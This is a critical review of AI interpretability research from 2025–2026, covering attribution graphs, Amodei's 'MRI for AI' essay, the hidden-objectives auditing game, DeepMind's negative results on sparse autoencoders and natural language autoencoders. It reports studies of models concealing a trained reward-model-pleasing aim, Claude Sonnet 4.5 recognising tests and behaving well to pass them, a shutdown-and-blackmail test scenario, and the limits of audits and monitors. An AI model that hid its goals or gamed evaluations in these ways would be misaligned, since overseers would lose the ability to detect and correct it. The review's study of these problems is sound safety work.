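Ten months after the feature paper, Anthropic's researchers had a way to look for the missing circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph for each prompt.

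A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) process the information at each token. The researchers begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what the MLP layers do. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with a large set of features, but it has to produce the result of a computation instead of rebuilding an activation:

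$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ turns these strengths into a contribution to layer $\ell$. "Cross-layer" means a feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

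With the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, the researchers have a "replacement model", and this is what they actually study. It is an imperfect substitute. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. (The test was fairly hard, since the researchers left out prompts where the original model was more than 80% confident.)

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" to the substitute to correct the transcoder's errors, and they fix its attention patterns to those of the original model. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These corrections force the outputs to match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

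The researchers can now calculate how much each feature contributes to another. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and the connection from $s$ to $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the total input to feature $t$, which becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "say Austin" has a threshold of 2. It receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature, and −0.2 from everything else. The total is 3, so the feature is active. Without the contribution from "Texas" the total would be 1, and the feature would be silent.

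The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of such connections. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections typically remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand, name the groups, and draw the simple diagrams that appear in the paper.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

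Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features for saying a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". Since the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

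In the best test, the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if Claude had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

However, the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". Anthropic's post for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), omitted the shortcut before any journalist had covered the finding. It says that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The paper supports the claim that the model combines facts, but not the claim that it does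 so instead of using a memorized response.

### Planning a rhyme

In the other well-known example, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme.

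When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which made sense but no longer rhymed. The same changes had no effect at any other token. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features made the comparison "like a" more likely, which leads naturally to an animal. In a random sample of 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

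This is good evidence that Claude can plan a line ahead, but it doesn't show how often Claude does so unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether Claude had no plan in the other half or the transcoder failed to capture it. Anthropic's post generalizes this to "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". In the example, the "many words" are the seven words of one line. The post's next sentence ties the evidence to poetry, but the post doesn't mention that the features appeared in only about half of the poems.

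### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure measures how often the method gave insight, not how much of the model they understand or how many of their published findings are correct. Even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They call their examples "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and describe the selection as "undoubtedly a biased sample". They disclose this in the introduction, the year after Casper complained about selected examples.

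Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In one example, Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in several languages, and the crucial step seemed to run through attention. Lindsey and colleagues say this step is "invisible to our current approach".

The substitute may also reach the right answer by a different route from the original model. To guard against this, the researchers named their groups of features before experimenting on the original. They warn that their procedure guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment, so they give most weight to changes in Claude's actual answers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a transcoder can mislead, using a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a chain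 of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid the real path. The usual penalty for using too many features encouraged this error. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. If the same thing happens in Claude, it casts more doubt on the direct path from Dallas to Austin than on the chain through Texas, because the error removes intermediate steps rather than inventing them.

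Outsiders could check this work more easily than they could check the 2024 paper. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend it.

### From "a fraction" to "perfect HD"

At the time of the release, Fortune published a long news report by Kahn (2025), *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, and Time published one by Perrigo, *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. Comparing the two reports with Anthropic's post would show which of the limits stated in the post they relayed to readers.

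| Limit | Anthropic's post | Kahn (Fortune) | Perrigo (Time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method captures only part of the computation | yes | yes | yes |
| A short prompt takes hours of human work | yes | yes | yes |
| The tool only approximates the model | partly ("artifacts") | yes | no |
| The graph doesn't explain attention | no | yes | no |
| Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | no | no | no |
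| Planned words in about half of the poems | no | no | no |

Kahn reported more of the limits than Anthropic did in its own post. But the post left out the two figures from the paper that would have helped a general reader most, the quarter and the half, and neither journalist restored them, though either would have fitted into one sentence.

The newsrooms added claims of their own. Kahn writes that the researchers "say they have made a fundamental breakthrough", but the phrase in the post is "significant progress". He also extends the findings to "probably most other LLMs", although Lindsey and colleagues studied one model and say they can't guarantee that the mechanisms operate beyond their examples.

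Perrigo makes the strongest claim. He writes that the tool let researchers see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active at any step, and that "every computational step is laid bare". This is partly true, since a developer can print every number in the model, but the features and circuits come from the approximate substitute. Perrigo later quotes Anthropic's statement that the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", and adds that researchers have "zero visibility" into much of the rest. The article does not reconcile this with his earlier claim.

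Descriptions of one experiment grew stronger between the paper and the press. The researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem with a wrong hint about the answer, and Claude worked backwards from the hint to invent a matching intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude "confabulates" the step. Anthropic's post calls it "fake reasoning" and says the researchers caught Claude "in the act". Kahn writes that Claude is "capable of lying" to please a user, and VentureBeat's headline said that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". Lying normally requires an intention to deceive, and the experiment didn't test for one. The newsrooms chose the word, but Anthropic's post had already made the behaviour sound like wrongdoing.

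Shorter reports varied just as much. The headline of Pastor's *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box* ends with "Until Now", which neither the paper nor the post supports. TechSpot said that language models are still among the least understood mass-market technologies and that the method had helped Anthropic map "some of the inner workings" of Claude. That simplification is fair, and it is no longer than the exaggerated ones.

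Some of the boldest wording came from a researcher, Joshua Batson, the corresponding author of both papers. He told Fast Company Middle East that if one can explain why a model chose each word, "you can kind of unpack the whole thing". He presented this as the team's goal. He also told Fortune that within "another year or two", researchers would understand how these models think better than how people think. His reason was that researchers can run any experiment they like on a model, which is a real advantage over neuroscience. But he gave no way of measuring either kind of understanding, so it will be hard to say in March 2027 whether he was right.

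## Dario Amodei's essay on an "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic's researchers published their attribution graphs, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that people must learn to see inside AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, and that recent breakthroughs had given them "a real chance of success". He had compared the research to an MRI scan when he spoke to Time in 2024, and in the essay he predicted a true "MRI for AI" and said when he expected it.

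Amodei argues that because developers grow these models rather than design them, they can't predict everything a model will do or rule out dangerous behaviour. Deception especially worries him because a model that deceives well will pass a test of its behaviour. He compares such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Experts also find it hard to agree on how large the danger is, because nobody can look inside a model to settle the matter. Researchers have made models lie in somewhat artificial experiments, but Amodei thinks there is no solid evidence yet of a general drive for power in real use.

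Amodei would like developers to give each advanced model a "brain scan", a checkup very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. They would then try to fix the problems with further training and scan the model again. In a footnote, he warns against training a model directly on the scan's results, because the scan would no longer be an independent check.

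### What he claimed, predicted and asked for

Amodei acknowledges that researchers have found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that there is still a gap between theory and practical value. But he also feels that the field is "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He says that a year earlier nobody could trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts in it, and "today we can". That claim is too broad, since attribution graphs gave researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

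He also says that Anthropic found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. That is the size of the largest dictionary, including the 65% of entries that were dead. If "found" means "seen to respond to something", the figure is nearly three times too high. The error hardly affects his conclusion, because he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and researchers have found only a small share of them whether the figure is 3% or 1%.

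Amodei forecasts that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). He would "bet strongly" on this if the field stays on its current trajectory, but he gives no calculation.

Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A company can set a goal it doesn't expect to reach, so this isn't a second forecast. But a tool that met this goal would already be much of the MRI that Amodei expects in 2030 at the earliest. The two dates are compatible if the goal covers easier problems or less advanced models, but the essay doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems".

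Amodei wants governments to adopt "light-touch" rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes a legal duty to scan models, at least for now, because it isn't clear what such a law should require. This follows from his own account of the evidence, and someone who wanted to oversell the technique could easily have asked for that legal duty.

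His third request is for export controls on chips to China. He hopes these would give democracies a lead of one or two years in AI, part of which they could use to get interpretability ready. He thinks that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they arrive in 2027 and the MRI arrives in 2030, the gap is three years, which is longer than the lead he hopes for. He admits in a footnote that he is quite sceptical that companies would slow down even within democratic countries, in which case nobody would use the lead. Amodei supports export controls for other reasons too, so these problems weaken only the argument from interpretability.

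### The auditing game

To show that finding features and circuits can help researchers find faults, Amodei describes one auditing game, in which a "red team" planted a flaw and several "blue teams" looked for it. He correctly reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them "productively applied interpretability tools". But the essay omits what the teams needed to succeed, which Anthropic had explained the month before in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

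The flaw concerned reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human judges by scoring a chatbot's answers during training. The red team made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, since the 52 behaviours have nothing else in common. The red team also trained it never to admit this aim.

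Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. After a period of open-ended investigation, the red team showed them one of the odd behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the other behaviours that shared it. The three teams that could search a sample of the model's training data answered correctly. They did so by finding the documents about reward models, from which they could get the whole list. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

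The teams tried several methods that didn't require looking inside the model. They asked the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of an answer for it, phrased as its private notes on what not to mention, and its continuation sometimes mentioned reward models.

The best team used a sparse autoencoder. One researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded to text about errors in reward models, and the texts that activated it most led the team to the crucial documents in 90 minutes.

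Anthropic was astonished at first, because the researcher seemed to have extracted concealed information from the model. As a baseline, its researchers then put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, and it found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so nobody needed to look inside the model to connect them.

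The autoencoder did better in a later test. If an auditor searches the training data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette, they get other recipes. But features for errors in reward models were active while the model wrote such a recipe. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. This is an advantage over search, though the researchers already knew the answer.

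Anthropic concludes that its work so far "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice". Amodei's description is more favourable, mainly because he doesn't mention the training data or the semantic search. He does accurately call the experiment a way to gain practical experience.

The game was also small and in some ways easy. Anthropic warns that a real flaw may not come from a handful of documents that explain it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later report on automating such audits, notes that human auditors can't play the same game several times, which makes the results hard to replicate. The game also used a single model that every team knew was flawed, so it didn't test whether teams would report flaws in a sound model.

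### How the analogy with a medical scan holds up

Physicists can calculate how hydrogen nuclei in the body respond to an MRI scanner's magnetic fields and radio waves, so a radiologist knows what a bright patch on the image measures. No comparable theory exists for sparse autoencoders, so researchers have to work out what each feature means from examples.

Doctors can also check a scan against a biopsy, an operation or the patient's later health. Researchers have no such reference for a language model's features, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, aren't sure that a set of "true concepts" even exists. To have a reference, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The percentage may be quite different for a real model, but a method can evidently miss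 most features and still look successful when there is no reference to check it against.

For faults, as opposed to features, researchers can create a reference by planting them, as the red team did. With enough planted faults and enough healthy models, they could measure error rates. A test's sensitivity is the share of flawed cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound cases that it correctly passes. If $p$ is the share of models that are flawed, the chance that a flagged model really is flawed is

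$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models have a serious hidden flaw and that a scan has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 2,000 models, we would expect these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
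| Sound | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Only 90 of the 185 flagged models are flawed, or about 49%, so a flagged model is about as likely to be sound as flawed, even though the scan sounds very accurate. The scan would still be useful, because a flagged model is nearly ten times as likely to be flawed as one picked at random, and a developer could examine it further. A second test of the flagged models, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, would flag about 81 of the 90 flawed models and 5 of the 95 sound ones. A model that failed both tests would have a 94% chance of being flawed.

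Nobody knows any of these numbers for current AI models, including the share that are flawed. The tests also may not be independent, which is why Amodei's footnote about training on the scan matters. If developers keep adjusting a model until the scan looks clean, they may remove the flaw, or they may only make the scan worse at detecting it.

MRI can itself produce false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and detected apparent brain activity. A brain scan consists of thousands of small measurements, and a few will look significant by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this lesson to AI, with a network with random weights in place of the salmon. If a method produces a convincing explanation of such a network, it can't be relied on to explain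 a trained one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, recall the saliency map, a popular technique that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its decision. A 2020 study found that some of these persuasive-looking maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also use the analogy to argue against Amodei. They write that an MRI scan can detect blood flow and show which areas of the brain are associated with certain tasks, but it can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. Amodei describes the aim as a "highly precise and accurate MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, which is much more than a hospital MRI reveals about a brain. His other description, a checkup that finds most serious problems, is closer to real medicine and probably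 easier to achieve.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, while Anthropic was reporting on its auditing game, Google DeepMind's team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had reasoned that if these tools would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already do something useful that simpler methods can't. They chose a task that matters to developers, recognising harmful user requests.

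The researchers used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 4,000 training examples. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get round the model's safeguards. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous question contained. To test whether a detector generalised, they ran it on different datasets with jailbreaks and disguises that it hadn't seen in training.

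An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new examples as well. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new ones. The researchers had expected it to do better, since a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

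The features did help the researchers discover that their two original datasets differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. But the researchers thought they could probably have found this without autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, reports similar results on such tasks with simple baselines.

Smith and colleagues expect autoencoders to remain useful for exploring mysterious failures, and mention auditing as a possible use. But they doubt that autoencoders will be a "game-changer", and suspect that the field has invested too much in them.

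A linear probe also reads the model's activations, so its success supports the general idea of looking inside a model. But developers have to train the probe on labelled examples of what it should detect. That works for harmful requests, of which they have thousands, whereas Amodei's scan is supposed to find problems that nobody has thought to look for. Autoencoders were attractive mainly because they can be trained without such labels, and so might find these problems.

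By the end of 2025, the team had changed its programme more broadly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering" in favour of whatever would most help make advanced AI go well. Its researchers now measure their progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress on the larger goal. They regret much of their work in 2024, when they made autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful.

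Their favourite example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of programme, Nanda (2025) concluded that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

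This is better evidence for Amodei than the auditing game was, because the model was a commercial product, nobody had planted the problem, and examining the model's internals changed the result of a safety test. It falls short of an MRI, since the researchers used interpretability to fix a behavioural test and still measured the misbehaviour by watching what the model did.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the pragmatic programme, arguing that scientific breakthroughs usually come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team replies, in effect, that curiosity is fine if researchers ground it in some test, because it is "easy to fool ourselves".

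### Can interpretability catch a deceptive model?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had already answered Amodei's line of argument in a personal post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, soon after the essay came out. He agrees that a clever enough deceiver could fake good behaviour, and he once believed that this made interpretability the only way to be sure of catching it. He now calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because people reject behavioural tests that can fail without asking whether interpretability can fail too.

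Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers may misread what they find. These problems are worse when checking for deception, because the developer wants to prove that something is absent. If an auditor finds no features for lying, the model may be honest, or the auditor may have missed the features that matter. Nanda sees no way to know how much of a model one has to understand before a negative result is convincing.

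A commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50% of the tiny part of a model it is meant to explain. Nanda objected that even a 99.9% explanation might include things that nobody had really understood.

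Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, at least for AI far more intelligent than people. He wants to combine imperfect methods, including reading the model's written reasoning, setting traps for it and examining its activations. Interpretability would add a signal whose errors differ from those of the other methods. This could be valuable because, in the invented scan above, one alarm meant a 49% chance of a flaw, while two independent alarms meant 94%. Nanda's pessimism about reliability is therefore compatible with investing heavily in the field. He also says he isn't very confident about the long run, partly because future AI systems might do the research much faster.

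Nanda originally presented his post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception. On closer reading, he realised that Amodei hadn't explicitly said this, so he changed the introduction and apologised. Amodei had made the weaker claim that interpretability was a realistic path to a reliable scan, which Nanda also disagrees with.

He has since become blunter about the field's original hopes. In a 2025 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described himself as a "big convert to probes", which he finds boring but effective. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised his view as that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

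### Whether the whole approach is mistaken

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than Nanda. They think that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its individual parts, is the wrong way to study something so complex. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They argue that if someone could explain the behaviour of a modern model, which takes up terabytes, in a paragraph, it should have been possible to build a much simpler model. Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and these will tend to be the unusual cases where the risks often lie.

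Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with examples from the field's record. Besides saliency maps, they describe a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences and to something quite different in another. They also cite DeepMind researchers who spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task, only for the explanation to get worse when the researchers slightly changed the question's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field deserves fewer resources.

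The record is a stronger argument than the weather analogy. A developer who wants to know why a model puts chocolate in omelettes doesn't need to explain the rest of the model's terabytes. An explanation of one behaviour can be short and still be right, just as a meteorologist can explain a particular storm. But an explanation tested on omelettes may still fail in unusual cases.

As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge, but later results support this part of the argument fairly well. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 and the linear probe that beat the autoencoders are both close to what he and Hiscott had in mind. Whether these count as successes for interpretability or for its critics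 depends mostly on how one defines interpretability.

The critics were also careless in one place. The newsletter edition of their article opens by saying Google DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". The edition on the AI Frontiers website says only that the company's researchers were deprioritising sparse autoencoders, which is what they had announced. A reader of the newsletter would have thought DeepMind had abandoned the field in March 2025.

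In August 2025, Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, defended the field against sceptics' claims, one at a time, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). Some sceptics say that large models are too complex to understand. Potts answers that people built these models and can examine them completely, while biologists keep studying cells without either advantage. Others say that the research never improves anything, and he responds with examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new way of attributing a model's decisions to parts of an image. The discovery of "induction heads", a mechanism for copying patterns, later led to better designs for language models.

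Potts leaves safety until last because he finds that criticism the hardest to answer. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour rather than from any circuit or feature, traced its causes by ordinary analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Potts writes that he would have been convinced interpretability could work for safety if it had played a real part, but "I still don't have a success story to point to here".

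If Potts's own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would fund interpretability as a long-term investment. He also advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Amodei, by contrast, wants the field to hurry because safety depends on it. They disagree more about strategy than about the facts, since Amodei also concedes that there is a gap between theory and use. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 came later and may be the kind of story that Potts was missing.

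### The 2027 goal in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic had less than three months left if "by 2027" means the start of that year, or a little over a year if it means the end. The evidence above doesn't come close to showing that interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems". The Sonnet 4.5 audit concerned one problem in one model, and it only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The human auditing game concerned one planted flaw. Anthropic has since tried newer tools in audits, including the natural language autoencoders of May 2026.

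Researchers can now measure progress better than they could when Amodei wrote. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The auditor is an AI agent, which, unlike a person, can play the same game repeatedly. It investigates the models with different sets of tools, some that work only through prompts and others, such as sparse autoencoders and steering, that use the models' internals. Researchers can compare the agent's results to measure how much each tool adds, which they couldn't do with only four human teams.

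A high score would show that auditors can find many kinds of planted flaw, which would support part of Anthropic's goal. It wouldn't show that they can find flaws "reliably". All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the share that an auditor uncovers measures sensitivity. To estimate how often a flagged model is actually flawed, researchers would also have to give the auditor models without flaws and count the false alarms. They would then have to show that the error rates hold for flaws that arise by accident and that developers don't already know about.

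## Turning Claude's activations into sentences, May 2026

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce results that someone still has to interpret. On 7 May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which describes a tool that writes its results in English, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic had already used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them.

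Anyone can read an NLA's output, so the tool is unusually easy to present to the public. The output is also easy to misread, because a second model writes it but it looks like a transcript of what Claude was thinking.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target, the model researchers want to understand. The describing model receives one activation, from a single token at a single layer, in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The rebuilding model then tries to reproduce the activation, a list of numbers, from the description alone. If it comes close, the description contains information about the activation in some form.

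Training reduces the average error of this round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(h)}\left[\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a description that the describing model $D$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The double bars, squared, mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and each $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from answering every time with the average activation $\bar{h}$:

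$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

As a made-up example, suppose that always answering with the average gives an error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Fresh copies of the target write nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained them on examples. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" where each passage stops. Opus saw only the passages, not the activations. The describing model then learned to produce Opus's summaries from the target's activations, and the rebuilding model learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

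Next, during reinforcement learning, the describing model writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes those that led to a smaller rebuilding error more likely. The rebuilding model keeps learning from the same descriptions, and a penalty discourages the describing model from drifting from readable English. By the end of training, the FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't reward accuracy, so a false description or a string of gibberish would earn the same score as a true description if the rebuilding model could decode it. In early experiments without the summaries from Opus, some runs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose. The method therefore relies on accurate English being a convenient way to carry the information, which the training doesn't test.

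The NLA also gets its writing style from the summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt to Opus "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentator's blog post, argues that part of every description is therefore Opus's idea of how a model thinking out loud should sound. This seems right, and is a reason not to be too impressed when a description reads like an inner monologue.

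### "Thoughts into text"

Anthropic's post for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". It says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and that the new method, unlike earlier ones, produces self-explanatory output. On its interpretability team's page, Anthropic says that it trains Claude "to translate its thoughts". This could suggest that Claude is reporting on itself, but the descriptions come from a separate copy with its own training.

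The paper mostly uses more careful language, such as "plausible interpretations of model internals", but some of the strong wording comes from the paper itself. Its abstract refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, though the paper later says that nobody can observe what the model believes.

The post says that researchers can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate, because they don't know what thoughts an activation encodes. They instead "consider an explanation to be good" if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, so an explanation can be good by this definition without being true.

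Anthropic also released a short video called "Translating Claude's thoughts into language". The blog post says the video frames the work as "mind reading". jc-aiwiki's notes on the video quote a more modest claim, that the method "takes a step in this direction". They also quote the video as calling a close match between the original and rebuilt numbers "a sign that the translation text was accurate".

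That sentence is defensible if "sign" means weak evidence, but others strengthened the claim when they repeated it. A diagram by jc-aiwiki presents a match as meaning that the translation is faithful. Digifella's *Anthropic’s Research* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that a close match "confirms the accuracy" of the text. The rebuilding test can't confirm accuracy, for the reason given above, and an independent experiment later demonstrated the problem.

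### How often Claude notices a test

The video's main example is a safety test in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Developers want to know whether Claude will blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the NLA's description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Claude may therefore have behaved well because it suspected a test, as Sonnet 4.5 had.

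As evidence that this is common, the post states that on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, "NLAs indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". The figure is 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

These percentages depend on a counting rule that the post doesn't mention. Describing every token would be impractical, because at about 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript would need about five million tokens of descriptions. The researchers chose 50 tokens at random from Claude's responses in each transcript and had another model judge whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation. They counted the whole transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

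A simple calculation shows how much this rule matters. If every description had the same independent chance $q$ of being flagged, the chance of flagging a transcript with $n$ sampled tokens would be

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $n = 50$, a $q of 0.6% is enough to produce 26%. Sampling 10 tokens would have given about 6%, and sampling 200 about 70%. Descriptions from the same transcript aren't fully independent, so the true effect of sample size is probably smaller. Still, another equally reasonable rule would have given Anthropic a different headline number.

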